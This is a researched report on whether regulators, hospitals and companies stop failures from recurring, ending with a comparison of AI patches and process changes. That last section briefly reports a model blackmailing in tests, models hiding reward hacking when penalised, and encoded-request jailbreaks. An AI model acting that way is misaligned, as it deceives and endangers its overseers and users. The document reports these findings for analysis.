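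The effect of management systems is harder to measure in aviation because crashes are so rare. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one fatal accident per five million flights, or one every ten years. By the rule of three, it would have to fly for 30 years without a fatal accident before anyone could be 95% confident that its new safety management system had reduced the risk at all. Researchers can pool data from many airlines, but if a regulator requires all of them to adopt the system by the same date, no airlines are left for comparison. If a country's accident rate then falls, better aircraft, training or air traffic control could also explain it. Minor incidents are common enough to count, but a new system also changes how many of them staff report.

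### A fine or a management system?

None of these studies compares a management system with a fine on the same outcome at the same kind of company, though two come fairly close.

Potoski and Prakash's study of violations included both certification and past penalties in one statistical model. Certification was associated with less time in violation, while the size of the penalties a plant had paid in 1995 and 1996 had no detectable relationship with its compliance in 2000 and 2001. These two results can't be compared fairly, because the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plants that seek certification but not for the kinds that are fined. In the same model, each additional past inspection was associated with slightly more time in violation, presumably because regulators inspect plants that have problems. The penalty estimate probably has the same bias. The penalties were also four to six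 years old by the time the researchers measured compliance.

Blackman took earlier fines into account when he matched certified plants with uncertified ones. For the fined plants, his study therefore nearly compares a fine followed by certification with a fine alone. He found no difference, but fined plants were only part of his sample, and his test could detect only a large benefit.

Certification reduced injuries by 20% in the American study of OHSAS 18001. The random inspections in California reduced injury claims by 9.4% over four years, according to ISHN. Although the two studies share two authors, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, comparing their figures doesn't show that management systems work twice as well as enforcement.

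The published figures don't show whether requiring management systems would reduce injuries more than inspections would, mainly because the 20% reduction comes from companies that wanted a certificate, while the 9.4% reduction comes from workplaces that had no say in whether they were inspected. For example, among 100 equally dangerous workplaces, ten might seek certification voluntarily. If a management system reduced injuries by 20% at those ten and had no effect at the 90 that wrote a plan only to satisfy the law, requiring one everywhere would reduce total injuries by 2%, compared with 9.4% from inspecting all 100. But if the 90 reluctant workplaces have more to learn, and a system reduced their injuries by 30%, the requirement would reduce total injuries by 29%.

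The studies also measured different things. The Californian researchers counted compensation claims in high-hazard industries, and the certification study counted injuries and illnesses that employers recorded. The 9.4% is the effect of a whole inspection rather than of a fine. The certified companies were already subject to inspections and fines, so the 20% is the effect of adding a management system to enforcement. The study didn't test replacing enforcement with a management system.

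Reviews that pool many studies have the same problems. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, concludes that enforcement appears to work more consistently but with smaller effects. It also finds limited evidence that intensive counselling has a strong effect, which is relevant to the doubts about consultation without penalties. These findings help show what has worked somewhere, but researchers in the original studies tried each measure on different companies, often for different reasons.

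A regulator could test whether management systems work better than fines by randomly assigning companies that had just committed the same violation to pay the usual fine, set up a management system instead, or do both. Researchers would then follow the companies for several years, using data from hospitals or insurers, and check whether the original cause had returned. OSHA could not waive the fine for a serious violation, but it might be able to choose at random which of the fined companies must also adopt a management system. That comparison may be more useful because regulators often ask for both.

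## Does root cause analysis prevent the same failure in hospitals?

Hospitals are the best place to test whether finding the cause of one failure prevents the next, because their records often show whether the same failure came back, which studies of factories rarely do. Since 1997 the Joint Commission has required a root cause analysis after the most serious events, and most American states require one too. England set up a national scheme for reporting patient safety incidents in 2003, according to *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*. Many of these events are also easy to recognise as failures, such as a sponge left inside a patient, and a large hospital performs enough operations for the same one to happen again.

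### One hospital's 302 investigations

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed all 302 root cause analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried out from 2001 to 2008. A typical analysis team had six to eight members, including senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved, and met once or twice.

Several types of failure recurred. Kellogg and colleagues counted 25 objects left inside patients, 13 errors in giving drugs and 9 procedures on the wrong part of the body. The hospital investigated all 25 cases of retained objects, yet new ones continued throughout the period.

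In 196 of the 302 cases, the team proposed no action. A team could close a case this way if it judged that staff had met the standard of care, but a hospital may be able to protect the next patient even when nobody fell short. In the other 106 cases, 41 of which involved a death, the teams proposed 499 actions. The most common were training (100), changes to a process (98) and reminders of an existing policy (76). Only 24 were changes to the physical surroundings, and 23 were changes to the computer systems. After one operation that left a sponge inside the patient, the team decided that the hospital's counting policy was effective, named human error as a factor, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. The National Patient Safety Foundation, which doesn't accept human error as a root cause, would say that this investigation stopped too early.

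Kellogg and colleagues think that failures returned because the teams chose poor actions, which is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The hospital performed 35,000 operations a year and left an object inside the patient in roughly one in 11,000, or about three a year. Chance alone would vary that number between one and five in most years, so the investigations could have cut the risk by a third without anyone noticing. Objects can also be left behind for different reasons. In another case, staff knew that the sponge count was wrong and ordered an X-ray, but the image missed part of the abdomen. A reminder about counting would not have helped that patient. The study shows that the same type of failure recurred, but it doesn't show how often the same cause did.

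### Mostly policies and retraining

The preference for weak actions extends beyond one hospital. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) examined all 227 analyses of the most serious events in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. Using the Veterans Affairs ranking, they rated 8% of the 1,137 recommendations strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the analyses, the team made no strong recommendation.

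Of the 227 analyses, 31 contained only weak recommendations, so most of the others would have met the National Patient Safety Foundation's minimum of one intermediate or stronger action. Grading the recommendations can't show whether that minimum is enough to prevent a recurrence.

*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled eleven studies, including the two above, from 171 hospitals in places including Brazil, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. It classed 223 of 4,579 recommendations (about 5%) as strong. Only 16 were engineering controls that force the right action, such as a connector that fits only the correct tube. None of the eleven studies described a specific method for getting from causes to recommendations. Investigators have methods for finding causes, such as fault trees and "five whys", but they apparently decide what to change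 just by discussing it.

Hospitals don't carry out everything they recommend, either. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that 45% to 70% of recommendations are implemented. In Victoria, analyses produced an average of five recommendations each, of which 0.4 were strong. If hospitals there implemented strong recommendations at those rates, they made about one strong change for every four to six analyses. The true rate may be lower, because strong changes such as redesigning equipment are harder to make than weak ones such as holding a training session.

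### Are patients any safer?

To find out whether root cause analysis reduces harm, Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues reviewed research published up to the end of 2018 in *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (2020). Only two of the 21 relevant studies could show, to some extent, that it had made patients safer. The researchers concluded that root cause analysis is useful for identifying causes but not for putting effective measures in place. However, some of the other studies examined recommendations or interviewed staff and could not have detected a benefit to patients, so the review shows a lack of evidence more than a lack of effect.

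The best evidence in favour comes from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) found ten studies of changes that these hospitals made after a root cause analysis, and all ten reported improvement.

That record is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the changes worked. All the studies looked back at changes the hospitals had already made, and they measured success in different ways. A ward that investigates after an unusual run of falls will probably have fewer falls the next year whatever it does, because of regression to the mean. Staff are also more likely to write up a change that worked than one that didn't.

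### The wrong lens, twice

Peerally and colleagues describe a case in which investigators found a cause of an error but the hospital left it in place. During a routine cataract operation, an experienced surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye. The surgical team soon noticed and safely replaced it. Investigators found that the surgeon had brought the correct lens into the operating room, an assistant had brought the wrong one, and the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, trained its staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks.

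A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into another patient. This time the surgeon had selected it.

The investigators had named the presence of a second lens in the room as a cause, but none of the listed actions would have kept one out. Peerally and colleagues blame such results partly on how hospitals borrowed the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries use expert investigators, while hospitals usually rely on local staff, who have 45 days to finish in the United States or 60 in Britain. These staff must keep working with the people they interview, and they may settle on a cause that suits everyone and leave out causes the hospital seems unable to fix.

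Like the National Patient Safety Foundation, Peerally and colleagues also object that the name "root cause analysis" implies a single cause. Some critics prefer the name "systems analysis", according to AHRQ PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from an American government agency. After the report is finished, hospitals have little incentive to follow up on the action plan, and the staff who reported the event may never hear the outcome.

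Hospitals also tend to investigate one event at a time and keep the results to themselves. Suppose ten hospitals each have one mix-up because two lenses come in similar boxes. Each might put up a warning poster, and nobody would see the pattern. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a 2025 study of health staff in Australia and other countries, participants said they had to rely on personal contacts to learn about reviews elsewhere because they had no system for searching them. Even a hospital that spotted the similar boxes couldn't redesign them. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which drug and equipment suppliers contribute to accidents but the investigating hospital has no authority over them.

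### Is the method at fault, or the way hospitals use it?

The consultancy Patient Safety Solutions responded to these papers in its column, *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, with "The RCA is not dead." In an earlier column, it had accepted most of the pitfalls that Peerally and colleagues described, but still considered root cause analysis probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture. On this view, hospitals need to do it better and should also investigate near misses. Peerally and colleagues partly agree. They call the method promising and want professional investigators, analyses that pool many incidents, and routine checks on whether the resulting actions worked.

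Some evidence supports the defenders. The National Patient Safety Foundation published its stricter version of the method in 2015, after nearly all the investigations that Kellogg's and Hibbert's teams studied, so neither study provides much evidence about the reformed version. How a hospital runs its investigations also seems to matter. The United Kingdom required hospital teams to analyse every hospital-acquired bloodstream infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. This was a central part of a successful national campaign, according to *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia*. When a hospital in Malta tried to copy the requirement in 2010, its clinical teams didn't treat the analyses as their job, and they took place only once the infection-control team took charge of them.

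But if hospitals in so many countries make the same mistakes with the method, using it well may be hard. The method also depends on a good safety culture, so it will help least in the hospitals where that culture is worst. The problem of many hands would remain even if every investigation were excellent. Kellogg and colleagues noted in 2017 that no trial had tested the method or the actions that came out of it, so the claim that a well-run version prevents recurrence is still mostly untested.

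### England replaces its framework

England's National Health Service (NHS) decided to change its rules rather than wait for hospitals to follow the old ones better. The old rules were the Serious Incident Framework, which dated from 2010 and was updated in 2015. *Closing investigations* explains that the framework's criteria for a serious incident focused on harmful outcomes, such as an avoidable death or injury. If an infusion pump stopped without warning but a nurse nearby kept the patient from harm, the hospital might have no duty to investigate, even though the same failure could kill the next patient.

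Couto and Welch (2026), in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*, report a general consensus that the old framework did not actively encourage learning or improvement. *Co-producing a safe mobility and falls informatics platform* reports that hospitals produced exhaustive reports that seldom led to meaningful change, a pattern the new policy aims to break. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of community mental health services, describes research that found root cause analysis ill-suited to suicides, where investigators rarely find a root cause.

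The NHS introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022 and made it mandatory for all NHS trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, from autumn 2023. The framework covers incidents that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Staff are expected to examine how the whole system produced an incident instead of looking for someone to blame, and organisations are expected to use data on all their incidents to find patterns.

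No published study appears to have tested yet whether fewer failures recur under the new framework. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (June 2026) comes closest, comparing the two kinds of investigation report in mental health care. Comparing reports can show whether investigators now consider a wider range of causes, but not whether patients come to less harm. The study also cites a recent review that found little research connecting investigations to improvements. A national evaluation will be difficult for the same reasons as in aviation: every trust had to switch at about the same time, and the framework may change which incidents staff report.

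### The same precautions for every patient

A hospital can also start from a common failure whose causes are well known and change how staff treat every patient. The best-known example concerns central venous catheters, tubes that carry drugs into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. In 2004, Peter Pronovost and colleagues began a programme in intensive care units in Michigan. Staff were asked to wash their hands before inserting a catheter, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, cover the patient with sterile sheets and avoid the groin if possible. They were also asked to remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

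In 2006, Pronovost and colleagues reported that infections in 103 units at 67 hospitals had fallen by 66% after 18 months, according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections; towards a paradigm shift*. The median rate was zero by then, so at least half the units had no infections in the latest period. However, the researchers compared the units with their own past, without a control group.

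A similar programme in 192 Spanish units cut the risk by 50% in 18 months. In one Spanish region, catheter infections fell in intensive care between 2007 and 2019, while some kinds rose on ordinary wards. This counts somewhat against the idea that infections were falling everywhere, although the wards used different types of catheter. The improvement in intensive care also did not carry over to the rest of the hospital.

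England tried to repeat the Michigan result from 2009 to 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, but units varied greatly in how they detected and reported them. Infections were also already falling, and the health service was making other changes. Suppose a unit's rate fell by 60%, from 5.0 to 2.0 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. If it would have fallen to 2.5 without the programme, the programme reduced infections by only 20%.

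*Explaining Matching Michigan*, an observational study of the English units, gives reason to doubt that the programme caused most of the fall. The programme had little impact in 11 of the 17 participating units studied, where the main and sometimes only response was to start collecting data on infections. Staff generally followed the recommended precautions, but so did staff in two units outside the programme. Michigan's results may have been better partly because its hospitals had more room to improve.

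### Where the cycle breaks down

Hospitals seem to fail most often when choosing what to do about a cause they have found. This is the best-documented weakness, and the wrong-lens case shows how much damage it can do. But an action's strength can't fully explain whether it works. Michigan's units relied heavily on training and checklists, which rank as weak or intermediate actions, and infections still fell sharply. Staff took the same precautions with every patient, and the units counted infections per 1,000 days of catheter use, so they could see within months whether the change was working.

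Few root cause analyses lead to a check like that. The lack of checks may matter more than the choice of action, because a hospital that learns a poster has failed can try something stronger. In the wrong-lens case, managers could have counted how often a second lens was still in the operating room, instead of waiting for another mix-up. They would probably have known within weeks whether their new protocol had changed anything.

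## What happens when a regulator compels a company to change its processes?

Hospitals rarely face consequences for failing to check whether a new protocol works. A regulator can create consequences for a company by ordering it to set up a management system and threatening a penalty if it doesn't. But a company under threat may promise whatever will end the regulator's scrutiny.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when a promise to self-regulate leads to better compliance, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies had a reason to make such promises, because since the mid-1990s the Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the penalty for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects itself, if it also acts to prevent a recurrence.

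Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, and facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

Short and Toffel attribute the opposite effects of surveillance and threats to companies' motives. A company that volunteers probably has its own reason to comply, and frequent inspections stop it from becoming lax, whereas a threatened company may want only to end the threat. Selection could also explain part of the result, because regulators are more likely to threaten companies that are already in trouble.

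The finding raises doubts about consent orders, because companies usually sign them under threat and after a bad record. Unlike with a promise, the regulator can go to court if the company breaks a consent order, but it must first find out about the breach.

### Persuasion first, then penalties

The best-known scheme for combining cooperation with threats is the enforcement pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) to resolve a long dispute between supporters of punishment and supporters of persuasion. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes Braithwaite's view of the evidence, which is that "sometimes punishment works and sometimes it backfires", and that the same is true of persuasion.

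The regulator starts at the base of the pyramid by explaining the rule and appealing to the company's sense of responsibility. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company complies, the regulator goes back to persuasion. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat, and *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the model as arguably the most influential of its kind in recent years.

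Suppose 100 companies commit the same violation. After an inspector visits, 80 of them correct it. Another 15 correct it after a fine, and the last five do so only when they are about to lose their licences. A regulator that uses the pyramid makes 100 visits, brings 20 penalty cases and threatens five licences. If it fined every company instead, it would bring 80 unnecessary cases and annoy companies that would have cooperated. If it only used persuasion, 20 violations would remain.

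The pyramid works only if the regulator can tell whether a company has corrected the problem. If ten of the 80 cooperative companies only claim to have done so, the regulator will stay at the bottom of the pyramid with them when it should move up. Starting gently is also a poor idea when the next failure could kill people.

Braithwaite's *responsive regulation* lists several studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of corporate crime by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues. The review found the most consistent deterrence when regulators combined several measures, which supports using a mixture but doesn't show that persuasion should come first. In the simulation of American air pollution rules, damage rose sharply once the regulator stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. That supports the escalating penalties in the upper part of the pyramid but has little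 bearing on the persuasion at its base.

### Facebook and Twitter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can obtain an order and then seek a penalty if the company breaks it. Its privacy cases therefore begin with required changes to the company's processes, and any penalty comes later, sometimes much later.

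The FTC's first order against Facebook became final in August 2012. The FTC had accused the company of, among other things, telling users they could restrict information to their friends when apps used by those friends could also access it. The order imposed no fine, but it prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme, which an outside assessor would examine every two years.

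According to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed a warning about friends' apps from its main privacy page four months after the order became final, while it was still sharing data with those apps. In April 2014 it promised to stop letting outside developers collect data about the friends of app users. It then told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing went on until at least June 2018.

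If these allegations are right, the same type of failure continued for nearly six years under an order meant to end it. Assessments by the accountancy firm PwC didn't reveal the failure. PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook had known since 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users through an app.

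In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 33 days of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a much more demanding order. The FTC had evidently noticed the weakness in the assessments, because it required the new assessor to gather evidence independently rather than rely primarily on what managers said. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and report, within 30 days of discovery, any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter, with personal penalties for a false certification, and he lost the power to dismiss the officers who ran the privacy programme.

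The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it did not change Facebook's advertising business, which gave the company its reason to collect so much data. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the new order as well, partly because the new assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. Facebook rejected the accusation. The dispute is some evidence that the new assessments were better at finding problems, but it gives little reason to think that the $5 billion penalty had resolved them.

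Twitter's case better illustrates how narrow an order can be. In 2009, hackers twice gained administrative control of the service and sent false messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. The resulting 2011 order prohibited Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected users' information and required a security programme with regular outside assessments.

The FTC alleged that from 2014 to 2019, more than 140 million users gave Twitter a phone number or email address to secure their accounts, and that Twitter also let advertisers use these details to target them. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022, about one dollar per user. The government's complaint, as quoted in Business Law Today's *Twitter’s Deceptive Use of Customer Account Security Data*, alleged that Twitter "knew or should have known" that it was violating the order.

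The misuse of phone numbers broke the order but wasn't a repeat of the failure that had led to it. A programme designed to keep hackers out would not obviously detect how the advertising department used phone numbers. The new order was meant to close this gap by requiring Twitter to examine the privacy and security risks of new products. The original type of failure recurred in July 2020, when hackers tricked Twitter employees over the phone, got into the company's internal tools and posted a bitcoin scam from well-known accounts, again including Obama's.

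Neither case shows what would have happened without an order. Facebook might have shared more data, and hackers might have broken into Twitter sooner. But both show that a company can run the required programme for years, with outsiders assessing it, while breaking the promise the programme was meant to protect.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, about that software. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal penalty. It also agreed to strengthen its programme for preventing and detecting fraud and to report on its progress to the Justice Department for three years.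 The department didn't appoint an independent monitor.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet, but nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it to repair some rivets and closed it without the four bolts that held it. Nobody had recorded the work, so inspectors didn't check it.

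In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement by not setting up an adequate anti-fraud programme, which Boeing disputed. The missing bolts don't by themselves show that the settlement failed, because it concerned lying to a regulator and the bolts were a manufacturing failure. Even an excellent anti-fraud programme might not have caught them. The two failures may share a deeper cause, such as pressure to deliver aircraft quickly, but the sequence of events can't prove that.

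In a 2015 settlement, Boeing paid the FAA $12 million and promised, under threat of a further penalty, to improve how it managed quality and complied with the rules. In 2021 the FAA collected another $5.4 million because Boeing had missed some of the settlement's targets. In 2025 the NTSB attributed the door-plug accident to Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA for not making sure that Boeing dealt with repeated failures in that process.

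After the door plug accident, the FAA capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. To get the cap raised, Boeing had to convince the FAA that its production system was under control. In May 2024 it submitted a plan with six measures, including how well employees knew their jobs, how many hours they spent redoing work, and how many unfinished tasks moved down the production line with an aircraft. These measures change from week to week, so tracking them is much more informative than waiting for another accident.

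In October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the FAA allowed Boeing to build up to 42 aircraft a month. That limit was still in place at the start of 2026, and Boeing planned further increases, each of which needed the FAA's agreement.

The limit may have had less influence than this account suggests. Boeing's own quality problems and a strike kept production below 38 a month for most of 2024, and Boeing reached that rate only around May 2025. Until then, the limit didn't reduce production, though Boeing knew it would need the FAA's approval to grow as planned.

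### Wells Fargo

Employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, largely to meet sales targets. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, roughly three days' profit. It also dropped the sales targets for its branch staff.

More failures came to light in the following year, including charges for car insurance that borrowers didn't need. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve prohibited the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank had to submit plans to strengthen its board's oversight and its management of risk, carry them out to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction, and have an outside party review the work. The order scheduled the first review for September 2018, but the Federal Reserve didn't remove the cap until June 2025, when it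 said the bank had met the conditions. It left the rest of the order in force at that time.

The Wells Fargo case is stronger evidence for compelled process change than Facebook, Twitter or Boeing, because an outside authority eventually judged that the bank had met the conditions. It is weaker evidence that the cap prevented the fake accounts from recurring, because the bank had removed the sales targets, their most obvious cause, more than a year before the cap. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. The order shows that a bank of this size can have many problems besides the most publicized one. It doesn't show that the new controls had failed, because much of the conduct began before 2018.

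### A fine ends, a limit continues

A limit on a company's activity keeps costing it money until the regulator is satisfied, so the company has a reason to finish fixing its processes. Once a company has paid a fine, that fine motivates it only as a warning about the next one.

Suppose a company has just paid a $300 million fine, and repairing the process that led to it would cost $100 million. If the company leaves the process as it is, it has a 10% chance of paying the same fine again. The repair would therefore save an expected $30 million, which is less than it costs. Now suppose the regulator instead forbids the company to expand until it makes the repair, which costs the company $20 million a month. The repair pays for itself if it ends the restriction five months earlier. The company now loses money by waiting, even if it doubts that the regulator would catch it a second time.

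A limit also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which must produce evidence that its process works to get the limit lifted, whereas a regulator must find another violation to impose another fine. The FDA used the same approach when it threatened to hold up Boston Scientific's new devices, and the state attorneys general tried something similar when they called on OpenAI to suspend its testing.

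A cap on growth can make it harder for a bank's customers to borrow, or make airlines wait longer for aircraft. It also doesn't stop existing activity, so Boeing kept building aircraft in the factory where the bolts had been left out. The company has an incentive to satisfy the regulator, which it can do without fixing the process if the regulator can't tell whether the process is fixed. If the conditions for lifting the limit are vague, the company may spend years guessing how to meet them, and if they are too easy to meet, it can return to its old habits once the limit is gone. No controlled study compares such limits with fines, and one is unlikely because regulators impose these limits on so few companies.

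### When aviation regulators waive the penalty

Aviation authorities also do the opposite, waiving punishment for a company or pilot who admits a mistake and corrects it. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If the FAA later discovers the violation, it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence, as long as the pilot reported it within ten days and had not been found in violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Airlines can disclose their own violations under similar programmes. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, reporting is worthwhile even when the chance of discovery is small, because the fine for a reported mistake is close to zero.

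In 2015 the FAA extended this thinking to violations its own inspectors find. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, an inspector can respond with a "compliance action", such as counselling, training or a change to the company's procedures, instead of a penalty. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out in *Aviation Safety* (2020) which violations qualify.

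| FAA response | Type of violation |
|---|---|
| Correction without a penalty | Simple mistakes and flawed procedures, if the company or person is willing and able to comply |
| Inspector may refer the case for a penalty | Repeated violations |
| Inspector must refer the case to the FAA's lawyers | Intentional or reckless conduct, an unacceptable safety risk, failure to complete a corrective action, lack of the care or judgment needed to hold a certificate, or any case where the law requires enforcement |

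A company that promises a correction and doesn't complete it therefore loses its protection, which makes the programme a small enforcement pyramid.

The programme changed what inspectors do. GAO's figures for seven FAA offices add up to 9,079 enforcement actions in 2012 and 2,661 in 2019, a fall of 71%. Most of the fall was in milder measures such as warning letters, while fines and suspensions declined only slightly. The median fine stayed between about $5,000 and $6,000. Officials in six of the seven field offices that GAO interviewed found it easier to get companies to cooperate.

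None of this shows that fewer violations recurred. When GAO examined the programme, nobody had evaluated its effect on safety, and three of the eight FAA offices had no plans to do so. The old approach offers no baseline either, because GAO (2004) found that the FAA lacked the means to measure how well its earlier enforcement worked. GAO recommended then that the agency identify repeat violators.

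The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2021) later sampled 185 cases in which the FAA had asked American Airlines to correct a maintenance violation. In 171 of them (92%), FAA inspectors had accepted a root cause analysis that missed the true root cause. Inspectors had also closed cases before the airline had made the correction. Identifying the true root cause takes some judgment, but 92% is too high for differences of opinion to explain most of these cases. American had gone nearly two decades without a fatal accident, but an inspector who closes a case before the correction is made can't know whether it worked.

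Auditors examined the FAA's response to 36 in-flight engine shutdowns since 2011 at Allegiant Air, a smaller carrier. According to the DOT OIG's *FAA Needs To Improve Its Oversight To Address Maintenance Issues Impacting Safety*, FAA inspectors hadn't consistently recorded the risks or correctly assessed the root causes. The auditors wanted inspectors to consider the severity of the outcome when choosing between correction and a penalty. The FAA rejected this for unintentional mistakes, Broderick reported in *FAA To Enhance Compliance Program Management, Analysis*. The FAA's objection is reasonable, because two mechanics can make the same mistake and whether an engine stops in flight may depend on luck. Penalties based on outcomes would also discourage people from reporting the most serious events. A regulator could instead judge a mistake by the worst outcome it could reasonably have caused,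 as the National Patient Safety Foundation advises hospitals to do.

By May 2025 the FAA had shown GAO four years of annual assessments of the programme, which covered, among other things, whether companies corrected the violations that inspectors found. GAO accepted these as meeting its recommendation. However, the FAA conducted the assessments itself, and a violation can recur after a company corrects it.

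A later audit of SkyWest, a regional airline, suggests that the FAA still has trouble noticing when that happens. The FAA had dealt with 26 of 32 issues identified since 2021, according to AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices*. But the DOT OIG found that a problem with how the airline returned aircraft to service after maintenance away from its bases had gone unresolved for more than four years. It also found that inspectors didn't always identify recurring violations. The FAA's rules allow tougher action against repeat violations, but an inspector who treats each violation as new will keep giving the airline another chance to correct it.

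## How does patching an AI failure differ from changing the process behind it?

The FAA's inspectors sometimes closed a case before the airline had corrected anything. AI developers face a similar temptation, because they can often stop a visible failure within hours without changing the training that produced it. Once the failure is no longer visible, they have less reason to look for its cause.

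### From the output back to the release decision

The table lists five points where a developer can step in, from the closest to the user to the furthest upstream. The times are approximate.

| Fix | What it changes | How fast | What it misses | Does it carry over to the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | What users see | Hours to days | Bad answers in a form it doesn't recognise | Only if the developer attaches it again and it still fits |
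| Edited system prompt | The model's standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Anyone who uses the model without that prompt | Only if the developer keeps the instruction and the new model follows it |
| Training on the failed cases | Behaviour in similar cases | Days to weeks | Situations unlike the examples | Only if the developer repeats the training |
| Corrected rewards or training tasks | What training encourages | Often not until the next training run | Behaviour with other sources | Yes, if training starts after the correction |
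| Release test | Which models reach users | Days to write, then every launch | Anything nobody thought to test | Yes, if managers act on the result |

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. In the hospital case, it could block any dose above the drug's maximum. The model would still produce the overdose, and the filter might miss one written in grams instead of milligrams.

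The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. When Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept using goblins as metaphors in 2026, the company told it not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to The Decoder. The model still had the underlying tendency, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. A system prompt also protects only people who use the developer's own product. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that there may be no system prompt when other companies connect their software directly to the model.

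Further training on the failed cases changes the model itself, but may change its behaviour only in similar situations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this after an earlier model resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. Training a model to behave well in similar ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not in automated audits that the researchers had kept out of the training. Anthropic considers such fixes risky because they make a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

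Correcting the rewards addresses an earlier cause of the failure. Suppose the hospital system's training gave high scores to confident, complete answers. The model would then learn to name a dose even when the patient's weight was missing from the record. If the developer rewarded it for asking for the weight, that would help with every drug, including ones that had never caused an error.

A release test comes last because it acts on the company and doesn't change the model. If the model fails the test, the company has to find another fix. The first three fixes are usually patches and the last two are process changes, but the boundary isn't sharp, because a developer can also train on a much broader set of cases than the ones that failed.

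### Why the behaviour comes back

A fix built from examples may cover only those examples, because a model can respond very differently to two versions of the same request. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which some models refused harmful requests in plain English but complied when the same requests were in base-64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. A developer could train the model to refuse the base-64 versions too, but another encoding might still work.

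Training can also remove the sign of a failure without fixing it. Ezell and colleagues describe an experiment on models that wrote out their reasoning before acting. When researchers heavily penalised reasoning about reward hacking, the models could learn to hide what they were doing.

The next model may also lack the patch, because developers often train a new generation from scratch. If the training rewards still favour the behaviour, the new model will probably learn it too.

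ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" is a harmless but well-documented example. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word rose by 175%. Staff noticed the increase but didn't find it alarming. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other.

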